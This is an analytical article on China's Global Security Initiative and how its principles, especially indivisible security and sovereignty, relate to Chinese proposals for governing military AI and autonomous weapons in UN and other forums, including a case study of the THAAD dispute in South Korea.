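# China's Global Security Initiative and the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence

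## The Initiative and the forums where military AI is discussed

The Global Security Initiative (GSI), which President Xi Jinping announced on 21 April 2022, is China's statement of principles for international security. Chinese diplomats have since cited it in arguments over rules for the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss one part of the subject, weapons that choose their own targets. In November 2026 they agreed to draft an international instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. China takes part in those talks and has one of the world's largest armed forces and some of the strongest AI companies, so its principles matter to the outcome if they guide what its negotiators accept and what its forces do.

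### A speech, a paper and six commitments

Xi proposed the Initiative in one paragraph of *Rising to Challenges and Building a Bright Future Through Cooperation* (2022), a keynote he gave online from Beijing to the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference of political and business leaders. Most of the speech concerned the pandemic, economic recovery and Asia. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months before, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, named the "Ukraine crisis" among the reasons for the proposal in an article three days after the speech, *Acting on the Global Security Initiative to Safeguard World Peace and Tranquility* (2022). Wang also urged Asian countries to reject the United States' Indo-Pacific strategy and any "Asia-Pacific version of NATO".

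The fuller text came on 21 February 2023, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023). The Concept Paper has four parts: a short background, the principles, a list of priorities for cooperation, and a list of the meetings and organisations through which China hopes to pursue them. The principles are the six commitments of Xi's speech, with some explanation added. In plain words, they ask states to:

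1. treat security as "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable", which means something countries share and build through dialogue and development;
2. respect every country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and stay out of its internal affairs;
3. abide by the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, and reject blocs and the "Cold War mentality";
4. take every country's legitimate security concerns seriously, so that none gains security at another's expense (the principle of indivisible security);
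5. settle disputes by dialogue and consultation, since neither war nor sanctions resolve them;
6. deal with non-traditional threats, such as terrorism, climate change, cyberattacks and biological dangers, as well as traditional ones.

Little of this was new in 2022. Xi had set out the first commitment at a summit in Shanghai in 2014, and Wang traced the rest to long-standing Chinese foreign policy. The ministry gives the six commitments different roles. The first provides "conceptual guidance", for example, and sovereignty is the "basic premise".

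The Concept Paper is a non-binding political document. No other state has to sign it, it contains no obligations to ratify, and it sets up no body to check compliance. It is worded as an invitation, in which China "is ready to" cooperate, "calls on" other states, and "welcomes" their participation. The closest it comes to a measurable promise is an offer of 5,000 training places over five years for security professionals from developing countries.

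AI is number 15 of the twenty priorities for cooperation, between biosecurity and outer space, and shares the item with "other emerging technologies". It appears in neither version of the six commitments. In the two-sentence item, the ministry calls for stronger international security governance of AI and the prevention of potential risks. It notes that China has already issued position papers on military applications and on AI ethics, and offers more exchanges with other countries. It also supports "an international mechanism with broad participation", and frameworks, standards and norms that rest on "extensive consensus". The ministry does not mention human control of weapons, inspections or limits on particular systems there, and China's views on those are in the position papers.

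In the next item, on outer space, the ministry supports the negotiation of "an international legal instrument on arms control", whereas on AI it asks only for norms and a mechanism. Chinese diplomats in Geneva have gone further than that for one narrow class of weapon, so the difference does not prove that China opposes every treaty on AI. But the GSI itself does not commit China to one.

The GSI also cannot be the origin of China's policy on military AI, because China submitted its basic statement on the subject, the 2021 position paper, four months before Xi's speech. China later linked the two explicitly in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which opens with a paragraph encouraging all countries to implement the GSI and to build a governance framework for fields that include AI.

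Xi also proposed the Global Development Initiative in 2021, the Global Civilization Initiative in 2023 and the Global Governance Initiative in 2025. The Chinese government presents these and the GSI as a set, as the State Council Information Office did in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). That white paper still gives the GSI its own paragraph as a basis of arms control policy, but the Global Governance Initiative has lately been more prominent in UN meetings on weapons and AI. China's *Working paper* (2025) for a Geneva meeting that November invoked the Global Governance Initiative but not the GSI. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen similarly told other delegations in June 2026 that the Global Governance Initiative offered guidance for governing AI.

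### Weapons, software and the law of war

Military AI means any military use of AI, and much of it does not involve weapons. For example, it includes a program that uses an army's truck repair records to predict which brakes will fail next month.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a crew might launch a drone to destroy tanks along a stretch of road. The drone circles, matches a shape below to patterns in its software, and dives. The crew chose the road and the type of target, but no one chose that particular vehicle. UN texts use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and states still disagree about which machines it covers.

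A decision-support system works more like a car's navigation app, which suggests a turn but leaves the steering to the driver. A military version might sift hours of drone video, mark a building as a probable command post and recommend a strike, which an officer approves or refuses. The officer formally makes the decision, but one of the harder questions in the debate is how much that matters when the officer has only a few seconds or cannot see why the software picked the building.

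For years, governments discussed military AI almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), policymakers have paid increasing attention to AI across the military domain since 2023. The oldest forum, in Geneva, has a mandate for lethal autonomous weapons only, so discussion of targeting software that leaves the last step to an officer takes place largely in the newer forums.

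International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what soldiers may attack, and how. Three of its principles dominate the debate on autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and their property, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander should expect is excessive in relation to the military gain. The principle of precautions requires those who plan a strike to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians where they can, and call the strike off if the facts change. Governments in the Geneva talks have agreed that this law applies in full to autonomous weapons and that people keep responsibility for their use, which are the first two points in the United Nations (2022) text of their guiding principles. They have not agreed on whether the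 existing principles suffice or states urgently need new rules, which is how the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, frames the open question.

### Four places to make rules

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the oldest venue. It opened for signature in 1981 and has 128 parties. States add separate protocols to it on particular weapons. There are five so far, including a ban on blinding lasers, and China has joined them all. Many governments want a sixth, on autonomous weapons. The parties first discussed the subject at informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and at the end of that period they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group).

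The word "experts" is a little misleading, because the members are the parties themselves and diplomats do most of the talking. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group comprises every CCW party and also admits non-parties, international organisations, campaigners and academics. Not every party attends. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session. Outsiders can submit papers and hold lunchtime events. Egypt, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) were among the outsiders that submitted papers for the 2026 sessions.

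The group meets for ten days a year. The mandate in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) required it to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Review Conference, the parties' decision-making meeting, held every five years. Under consensus, a text passes without a vote if no party objects, so a single government can stop or dilute it. If the parties adopt a protocol, it binds only the states that then join it.

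In practice the method is slow, and small matters can hold it up. In September 2025 three regional groups reported that they could not find a candidate to chair that year's annual meeting. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, eventually nominated Uganda's ambassador, on the understanding that the meeting would shrink from three days to one and drop its general debate. The Review Conference overran its schedule and closed at nearly 5 a.m. on 21 November 2026. During one break that night, delegates spent a long time huddled around Russia's representative, according to The Standard's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

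In New York, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, decides by majority vote. All 193 UN members have one vote each, and no state has a veto, including the permanent members of the Security Council. Resolutions the committee approves go to the full Assembly, but they are only recommendations. In October 2026 the committee approved one calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the ICRC's count of 163 states behind it. Weeks later the smaller body in Geneva, which works by consensus, declined to give an immediate mandate for a binding treaty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, described the balance there as "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority".

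General Assembly resolutions have practical effects. They can ask governments for written views, as a 2024 resolution did on military AI, and they can open consultations to countries that do not attend meetings in Geneva. At one such consultation on autonomous weapons, Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's Dutch chair, addressed part of his briefing to delegations new to the process (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

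China prefers to address autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which its November 2025 working paper called "the most appropriate forum". This preference fits the "extensive consensus" of item 15. The CCW also makes decisions by consensus, which protects states with advanced weapons programmes from being outvoted, so the United States and Russia have the same incentive to favour it.

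The third forum is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in 2023. A host government convenes each summit outside any treaty, and ministers and officials attend alongside companies and researchers. The summits cover military AI as a whole, including decision-support systems. They produce political declarations that each government can choose whether to endorse, so the text does not need unanimous support. The United States and China both declined to endorse the declaration at the third summit, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China still sent a delegation, led by a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, and published an account of what he said there.

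Direct talks between the United States and China are the least formal setting. Both governments must agree to any meeting or outcome, and each decides what to tell the public. Their officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two leaders can reach an understanding like this more quickly than 128 delegations can, but it is not a treaty, and other states have no say in it.

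### The Chinese documents

None of the documents in the table below is legally binding on China or anyone else, but they differ in weight. A white paper comes from the State Council, China's cabinet, and states policy for the whole government. A position paper sets out a government's considered view for others to respond to. When China submitted its position paper on military AI in 2021, its ambassador called it the country's first proposal on regulating the subject, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). A working paper serves the same purpose as a position paper, but within a particular UN meeting, and carries a UN document number.

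Spoken remarks need the most care because the public often has only a summary of them. That applies to the Chinese defence ministry's comments in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), and to a 2018 statement that outsiders know largely through campaigners' notes. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) compared that statement with a position paper from the same week and found that the two did not match, so they have separate rows here.

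Several dates are when the foreign ministry posted a text on its website, as listed under *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. These can differ by a day or so from the date of delivery. For example, Xinhua (2022) reports that the ethics paper reached Geneva on 16 November, but the ministry lists it under 17 November.

| Date | Document | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Paper on lethal autonomous weapons | Position paper | National view, for the CCW expert group |
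| 13 April 2018 | Statement on a ban | Spoken statement | Delegation's remarks to the expert group; known through reports |
| 13 December 2021 | Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of AI (the "2021 position paper") | Position paper | National proposal to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference |
| 21 April 2022 | Xi's Boao Forum speech | Speech by the head of state | First text of the GSI |
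| 9 August 2022 | Working Paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems | Working paper | National proposal to the expert group; UN document |
| 16 November 2022 | Position Paper on Strengthening Ethical Governance of AI | Position paper | National view, for the CCW's annual meeting |
| 21 February 2023 | GSI Concept Paper | Policy paper | Foreign ministry text; open invitation to other states |
| 20 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Policy statement | National proposal |
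| 27 September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | Action plan | National proposal |
| 21 April 2025 | Submission on AI in the military domain | Written submission | Reply to General Assembly resolution 79/239 |
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Action plan | Policy text on the foreign ministry's list |
| 27 November 2025 | Working paper for the CCW's annual meeting | Working paper | National view; UN document |
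| 27 November 2025 | China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era | White paper | Official policy of the State Council |
| February 2026 | Remarks at the REAIM summit | Spoken statement | Foreign ministry summary |
| 11 March 2026 | Defence ministry remarks on military AI | Spokesperson's reply | Official comment to the press |
| 15 June 2026 | Shen Jian's address on military AI | Spoken statement | Summary of remarks to UN informal exchanges |
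| 22 July 2026 | Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance | Position paper | National view; covers AI in part |

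## Indivisible security and the rules China proposes

Of the GSI's six commitments, indivisible security bears most directly on military AI, because it concerns how one state's growing strength affects the safety of others. The phrase combines a factual claim, that each state's security depends on the security of the rest, with a rule that no state should strengthen its own security at another's expense. A government can accept the claim without following the rule. For example, two rivals may agree that each one's missiles endanger the other and still keep building them.

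The Concept Paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs affirms that states' security is interconnected and that no state should pursue its own security at the expense of others. It also extends the word "indivisible" to the ties between traditional and non-traditional security, between security rights and obligations, and between security and development. The rule against pursuing security at other states' expense is the part that matters for weapons.

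Under collective security, states agree in advance to act together to stop an attack on any of them, even by a fellow member. The UN Charter gives the Security Council the power to order sanctions or force for that purpose. Deterrence is the use of threats to persuade a possible attacker that an attack would fail or do the attacker more harm than good. Indivisible security is a call for restraint at an earlier stage, while states are still arming, and no one enforces it. Suppose a country stations long-range missiles near a border. A neighbour that relies on deterrence stations missiles of its own. Under collective security, other states act if the country attacks. Under indivisible security, the country should have considered its neighbour's fears before it moved the missiles.

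China accepts all three ideas. The ministry's Concept Paper praises the Charter as a "design for collective security", and the State Council Information Office's 2025 arms control white paper says China's nuclear forces exist to deter others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against it.

### From Helsinki to Boao

The phrase entered European diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement between the two Cold War blocs and the neutral states. Its preamble, which Salem Press reprints, recognises "the indivisibility of security in Europe" but does not define it. *A Letter from Moscow* (Graef and Kühn, 2022) traces how the meaning shifted. Western and neutral governments wanted it to mean that human rights applied inside the Eastern bloc, while the Soviet Union wanted recognition of its power and of Europe's existing division. In 1990, after Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms,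 the Charter of Paris declared every state's security "inseparably linked" to that of all the others and named democracy as the only legitimate system of government. The rule against gaining security at others' expense came only in 1992, at another summit in Helsinki, although it is usually credited to the Final Act.

Later texts combine the rule with other promises. In the *Astana Commemorative Declaration* (2010), the leaders of the 56 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) affirmed that each state is "free to choose or change its security arrangements, including treaties of alliance". Later in the same paragraph, they promised not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others and said that no state may treat any part of the region as its sphere of influence.

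Russia has built its case against NATO on the promise that states will not strengthen their own security at the expense of others. *Contested Interpretations of the Indivisibility of Security* (2022), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), traces the argument from the 1990s through a treaty proposal in 2009 to the draft agreements of December 2021. Moscow claimed throughout that NATO's enlargement and its activity near Russia's borders strengthened others at Russia's expense. In early 2022 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, wrote to Western governments asking them to define the principle, as reported in Agence Europe's *Lavrov calls on West to clarify its definition of principle* (2022). According to TASS, he complained that they treated the free choice of alliances as the cornerstone and ignored the condition attached to it.

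The Polish institute answers that choosing allies is part of sovereignty and that Russia quotes the texts selectively. It adds that Russia's own aggression forced its neighbours to adjust their policies, so the adjustments did not harm any legitimate Russian interest. Graef and Kühn are more critical of the West. They grant that Lavrov "does have a point" about Western governments' reading, which centres on the right to join alliances, and they argue that indivisible security has become real only for the West. But they also find that Russia leaves out human rights and the ban on using force, and they agree that it was seeking a veto over NATO's enlargement. NATO uses the phrase too. Its 2010 Strategic Concept described missile defence as a contribution to "the indivisible security of the Alliance", and it restated its commitment to the principle in 2022, according to the United States Institute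 of Peace's *How Should the U.S. Respond to China's 'Global Security Initiative?'*.

*China's New Global Security Initiative* (Van Oudenaren, 2022) calls China's use of "indivisible security" an "appropriation" from Putin's Russia. On the day of Xi's speech, the US State Department's spokesman likewise said that China was parroting the Kremlin. *The Chinese Offer of a Global Security Initiative* (Zha, 2023) argues that the idea was not new to Beijing. Zha, who teaches at Peking University, searched the archive of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and found security described as "indivisible" as early as June 1954, in connection with Korea. The wording appeared about sixty times before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The contexts varied widely, and some uses were quotations from American, European and Japanese sources, so the phrase was familiar in China but not necessarily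 a doctrine.

Russia is more closely connected to the rule than to the phrase. The *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February 4, 2022* (2022), which Xi and Vladimir Putin issued twenty days before the invasion of Ukraine, declares that no state can or should secure itself "at the expense of the security of other States". In it, China also supported Russia's proposals for security guarantees in Europe. Xi included the same rule in his speech at Boao eleven weeks later.

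The GSI adopts the principle of indivisible security without the freedom to choose alliances, which appears in the same paragraph of the Astana text. The Concept Paper protects each country's right to choose its social system and development path, and rejects "bloc confrontation". If Russia objects to a European government's choice of alliance, that government can cite the Astana text, whereas a government that faces a Chinese objection under the GSI has to argue from sovereignty in general.

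### The eight headings of the 2021 position paper

China's ambassador for disarmament at the time, Li Song, presented China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. This is the 2021 position paper, and its proposals fall under eight headings:

1. **Strategic security:** countries, "especially major countries", should develop and use military AI prudently, refrain from seeking absolute military advantage, and avoid miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance.
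2. **Military policy:** countries may develop advanced weapons and legitimate defences, but must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony.
3. **Law and ethics:** new weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, and states should reduce civilian harm and prevent misuse.
4. **Technological security:** weapon systems must be under human control, states must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and they should restrict the military use of AI data.
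5. **Research and development:** states should restrain their own research, keep people involved throughout a weapon's life, train operators and hold humans finally responsible.
6. **Risk management:** states should regulate military AI by tiers and categories, avoid using immature technologies that could cause serious harm, and limit proliferation.
7. **Rule-making:** governments should work with companies, researchers and others towards a universal regime based on broad consensus.
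8. **International cooperation:** developed countries should help developing ones to govern AI, and no one should use ideology or an overstretched idea of national security to block access to technology.

States in Geneva agreed on several of these points by 2021, including the application of humanitarian law and human responsibility for the use of weapons. The strategic clauses under the first two headings are more distinctive because they concern the balance of power between states, which humanitarian law does not regulate. A weapon could hit only lawful targets, under close human supervision, and still give the state that owns it an overwhelming military lead.

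### Advantage, war and hegemony

The ministry does not define "absolute military advantage". The word "absolute" matters because a state can lead in some field without having an absolute advantage, and under the second heading the ministry expects states to go on "developing advanced weapon systems". Under the same heading, it objects to "using advantages in AI technology" to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, but not to holding those advantages. Li Song's spoken version linked the two ideas more closely. According to SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, the ambassador opposed the use of AI "to seek absolute military superiority" and to undermine other countries' sovereignty.

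The ban on starting a war adds little to existing law, since the UN Charter already forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. A state that attacks another commits the same breach whether or not software chose the targets. States can still dispute who started a war, and attackers nearly always describe their action as defence. "Hegemony" is even harder to define. In Chinese official language it means domination by a great power, and in recent documents it usually refers to the United States.

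Almost every proposal in the 2021 position paper is phrased as something "countries need to" do, which includes China by implication. But the ministry names no system that China will give up and sets no limit on what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) may buy. By contrast, China makes an explicit commitment on nuclear weapons in the 2025 white paper, where it "unconditionally undertakes" not to use or threaten to use them against states that have none. The table compares China's demands of all countries with its own commitments in the two papers.

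| Subject | What China asks of others | What China undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" (2021) | No matching undertaking |
| Starting wars | Never use military AI to start one (2021) | A general policy of "striking only after being attacked" (2025) |
| Hegemony | Never use military AI to pursue it (2021) | Never to seek hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence (2025) |
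| Arms races | Prevent them (2021) | "Does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" (2025) |
| Missile defence | Stop developing and deploying global systems, a demand on the United States (2025) | To develop its own only for self-defence (2025) |

The arms-race pledge is the only entry in the right-hand column that mentions AI by name. In the same sentence, however, China says it will instead advance its "military intelligence", meaning the use of AI throughout its forces, in line with global military trends, its security needs and its own military development. A state that keeps pace with global trends in weaponry because its rivals are doing the same is in an arms race by most definitions. China can therefore expand its military AI a long way without admitting a breach, and no outsider could prove one from the wording alone.

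### How much of the policy comes from the Initiative

The 2021 position paper already contains the GSI's first commitment almost word for word. In its opening paragraphs, the ministry urges countries to embrace "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable global security", the vision Xi put forward in 2014. The paper does not use the phrase "indivisible security" or state the rule against pursuing security at others' expense. The closest link between the paper and the later doctrine is the February 2022 statement with Russia, in which the two governments accused certain states and alliances of seeking "unilateral military advantages to the detriment of the security of others". That sentence combines the 2021 concern about military advantage with the rule Xi announced in April 2022.

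The GSI therefore supplied a reason for a policy that already existed, and none of the eight headings depends on it. China linked the two in its 2022 working paper, and its ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, did so again in a lecture at the University of Geneva on 14 April 2026. According to People's Daily Online's *中国の軍縮大使「グローバル安全保障イニシアティブ主導でAIの軍事利用に関するグローバル・ガバナンスを推進」* (2026), a short report in Japanese, Shen described the GSI and the Global Governance Initiative as important conceptual guides for governing the military use of AI. Shen also endorsed the 2014 vision, a leading role for the UN and a framework built on full consultation and consensus. The report does not mention absolute advantage or security at others' expense, the two ideas that would tie the GSI to a particular limit on weapons. In the June address that Fudan University summarised, Shen cited only the Global Governance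 Initiative.

The strategic clauses change in the two recent white papers. In November 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper with a subsection on military AI, which cited the drone swarms, "intelligent weapon platforms" and AI-assisted systems used in recent wars. It said that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war, and that human control should prevent "unauthorized actions". It called for a quality control system, a risk response mechanism and more education in military ethics. It also made the arms-race pledge, which has no counterpart in the 2021 position paper.

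That subsection omits the request that states refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. A related phrase appears much earlier, where the white paper accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". The white paper does not name the country, but says it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which identifies it as the United States.

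On 17 June 2026, China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026). It surveys Chinese policy on everything from trade to climate, and its one sentence on military AI proposes that all countries act prudently and responsibly, keep weapon systems under human control "at all times" and prevent an AI arms race. China had made a first-person pledge the previous November, but here it returns to proposing what all countries should do. The change may only reflect the need for brevity in so broad a document, and China has not withdrawn the pledge. The white paper gives the official reason for the GSI more directly than the Concept Paper does, saying that China proposed it when "certain countries seek absolute security at the expense of other countries' security".

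### The argument, step by step

The Chinese documents contain the parts of an argument without ever laying it out in order. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Security is mutual, so a state that arms to protect itself can leave others less safe.
2. A decisive lead in military AI would make rivals deeply insecure, and they would respond in ways that endanger everyone, the leader included.
3. States should therefore forgo such a lead.

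Liu Xuelian of Jilin University gives the fullest Chinese defence of the idea that security is mutual, in a *People's Daily* article that the newsletter Tracking People's Daily translates and discusses in *The 'New Security Theory' of Xi's Global Security Initiative*. Liu argues that when a country's military strength grows, others become defensive or begin to arm, and that alliances deepen the division between states because they usually target a third party. Liu blames this on Western realism, the school of thought that expects states to compete for power. Realists describe the same spiral, which they call the security dilemma. Many of them think states cannot escape it, but Liu thinks they can, through dialogue that builds trust and a habit of shared responsibility.

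The claim that security is mutual holds for some technologies but not others. Concrete shelters protect a population without threatening anyone, whereas a long-range missile can serve defence or attack, and a neighbour has to guess which. AI is mostly like the missile, because similar software can schedule repairs, sort drone video or find mobile launchers, and outsiders cannot easily see which it is doing. The claim is therefore stronger for AI than for many older technologies. Even so, a state can be secure while its neighbour is insecure, as Graef and Kühn observe was true of Western Europe.

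The danger of a decisive lead is clearest with nuclear weapons. A nuclear state feels safe when it can absorb an attack and still strike back. It would lose that assurance if a rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers, and a missile defence could stop any missiles that survived the attack. The weaker side might then build more warheads, put them on higher alert or hand part of the launch decision to machines, all of which would also endanger the stronger side. China's 2025 white paper lists missile defence and military AI among the developments that disturb the balance between offence and defence.

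But much of military AI has no such effect. An army that predicts engine failures better than its rivals gains an advantage without disarming them. Advocates of deterrence add that a lead held by a state that does not want to attack can keep the peace by discouraging others from attacking. The Chinese answer is that rivals cannot rely on a state's good intentions, which may change with its government. That is a fair point, and it applies equally to China's assurances about its own forces.

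The last step of the argument is the weakest. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. If each would most like to lead alone, racing is the better choice whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and appealing to common interest does not change either side's choice. The outcome can differ if each side prefers joint restraint even to leading alone, because it expects a frightened rival to be dangerous. Each will then hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Liu quotes Xi as saying that the pursuit of "absolute or exclusive security is not workable". If governments believe this, they prefer joint restraint to leading alone, and agreement is possible. Even then, each needs good evidence that the other is holding back, and the 2021 position paper proposes no inspections, data exchanges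 or other means of providing it.

#### Whose concerns count?

The ministry asks states to respect "legitimate and reasonable" concerns but does not say how to judge whether a concern qualifies or who should decide. The European version of the principle broke down over this problem, with Russia calling NATO's enlargement a threat and Russia's neighbours calling it protection against Russia. Zha acknowledges that recognition of a country's security concerns is "more often than not contentious". A court could rule on such disputes, but states rarely let one judge their defence plans. The Security Council could also rule on them in theory, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its decisions.

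Liu answers that no country can define security unilaterally, and that states work out its meaning through interaction. On this view, the lack of an arbiter is deliberate, and states consult each other instead of seeking a ruling. Consultation can work when both sides want a settlement, but otherwise one state can keep objecting, and the principle does not specify when the other has taken the concern seriously enough to proceed.

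#### What would an absolute advantage look like?

Governments have limited strategic advantages before by restricting things they could count. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on interceptors and launch sites, which satellites could observe. AI has no obvious equivalent to count. The size of a military data centre is a poor guide to what its software can do, and an army can copy a program to a thousand drones without any visible change. The most workable definition would probably come from nuclear strategy, under which a state has an absolute advantage if it could disarm a rival without suffering serious retaliation. Few states, if any, could do this to a major nuclear power, so under this definition the clause would constrain almost no one at present. If any large lead counted as an absolute advantage, the clause would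 also restrict ordinary modernisation, including China's.

Shen has come closest to saying what the idea means. In *中国裁军事务大使沈健在2026年裁军谈判会议高级别周全会的发言*, Shen (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February that "individual countries" pursue absolute strategic advantage by keeping huge nuclear arsenals, strengthening alliances, placing land-based intermediate-range missiles forward and developing strategic missile defences. These are all familiar Chinese complaints about the United States, and none concerns AI. They show what China believes a state does when it seeks absolute advantage, but a general definition would also have to allow for China seeking it.

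#### Does the burden fall on the leader?

A promise not to pursue an overwhelming lead mostly favors states that trail, since they give up nothing by making it. The eighth heading of the 2021 position paper would also favor them, because removing barriers to technology would help them catch up. An American official could reasonably read the two together as a request that the United States stop competing for a lead and share its technology.

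China replies that unequal power justifies unequal duties. It says the same about nuclear disarmament, where the 2025 white paper gives the countries with the largest arsenals a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. The argument has some merit, because restraint matters most in the state nearest to a decisive lead. The clause is also worded generally, so if China took the lead in some branch of military AI, others could apply it to China, which could not easily argue that the rule was meant for Washington. How far the PLA is trying to gain such a lead is therefore a fair test of China's sincerity in proposing the rule.

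### A missile shield next door

A dispute over missile defense in South Korea shows how the principle of indivisible security works when both sides have reasonable arguments. North Korea tested a nuclear device in January 2016 and launched a long-range rocket in February. That July, the United States and South Korea announced that they would station a Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) battery in South Korea. THAAD is an American system that destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them near the end of their flight.

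China objected mainly to the battery's radar, which in its longer-range mode can detect objects well beyond North Korea. Chinese officials argued that it could observe China's missiles early in flight and pass the data to the missile defences protecting the American mainland. That would weaken China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Washington and Seoul replied that they would use the shorter-range mode and that the battery was there only because of North Korea.

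Under the rule as the GSI states it, each side can accuse the other. China can say that South Korea and its ally strengthened themselves at China's expense, and South Korea can reply that leaving its cities exposed to North Korean missiles would make China safer at South Korea's expense. Both concerns were real, and the rule gives no way to rank them. The same difficulty appears in the 2025 white paper, where China opposes missile defences that "undermine the legitimate security interests of other countries" and a paragraph later describes its own as purely defensive and aimed at no one, much as Seoul had described THAAD.

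The 2021 position paper would have helped China little here. One battery is far from an absolute advantage, and a defence against a neighbour that tests nuclear weapons is an obvious example of the "legitimate defense capabilities" that the ministry accepts.

If the battery ran on AI, new software would merge data from radars and satellites, separate real warheads from decoys and assign an interceptor to each warhead within seconds. This would let South Korea stop a large salvo that would otherwise overwhelm its defences. It would also worsen China's original worry, because telling warheads from decoys is the hardest task in strategic missile defence, and the data and methods might serve the American system as well. Reassuring China would become harder too. An inspector could confirm which way a radar faces, but the next software update might change what operators can do with its data without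 visibly changing the equipment.

In the real case, the outcome came from pressure and bargaining. In 2017 Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the authorities closed dozens of shops owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the land for the battery, mostly citing fire safety. Beijing never acknowledged that these measures were retaliation. They are hard to reconcile with the GSI's later position that sanctions do not resolve disputes. In October 2017 the two governments agreed to repair relations. The battery stayed, and South Korea's foreign minister told parliament that Seoul was not considering further batteries, would not join an American missile defence network and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance.

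The argument resumed in August 2022, four months after Xi announced the GSI. China's foreign ministry said that Seoul had also promised to limit the use of the existing battery. South Korea's new government replied that the earlier statements did not bind it and that the battery was a matter of self-defence.

A more useful rule would test whether the buyer could have met its need with something less alarming to its neighbour, such as a shorter-range radar or a system that keeps its data inside the country. The Concept Paper and the 2021 position paper contain no such test. Under such a rule, South Korea might have answered that no suitable alternative was available in time, or that it would have protected fewer people. China would have had to say what it could accept, as well as what it opposed. The two governments could still disagree, but they would be arguing more about radar ranges and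 data links, which engineers can measure, and less about each other's intentions.

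## Sovereignty, non-interference and access to technology

The GSI's second commitment is to uphold sovereignty, a state's supreme authority over its own territory and people, and non-interference, the duty of other states to stay out of its internal affairs. South Korea's new government relied on sovereignty in 2022 when it defended the THAAD battery as a matter of self-defence.

Governments disagree about how far that duty reaches. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice described unlawful intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide for itself, such as its political and economic system. Chinese officials take a broader view, often describing a foreign parliament's resolution or a minister's public criticism as interference, though neither coerces anyone.

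### Sovereignty in the rules for military AI

In the 2021 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes using a lead in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. The UN Charter already forbids invasion, so the clause matters mainly for acts short of armed force. A government might use AI agents to map a neighbour's electricity grid and leave malicious code there for a future crisis, or to run thousands of false accounts that discredit the neighbour's elections. International lawyers disagree about when such acts breach sovereignty.

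China went further in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Most of that text concerns civilian AI, though it also calls for all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible about military AI. In it, China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' social systems and social order. This wording protects any kind of political system, as well as territory. A government that censors its press could invoke it against a foreign chatbot that answers questions about its leaders.

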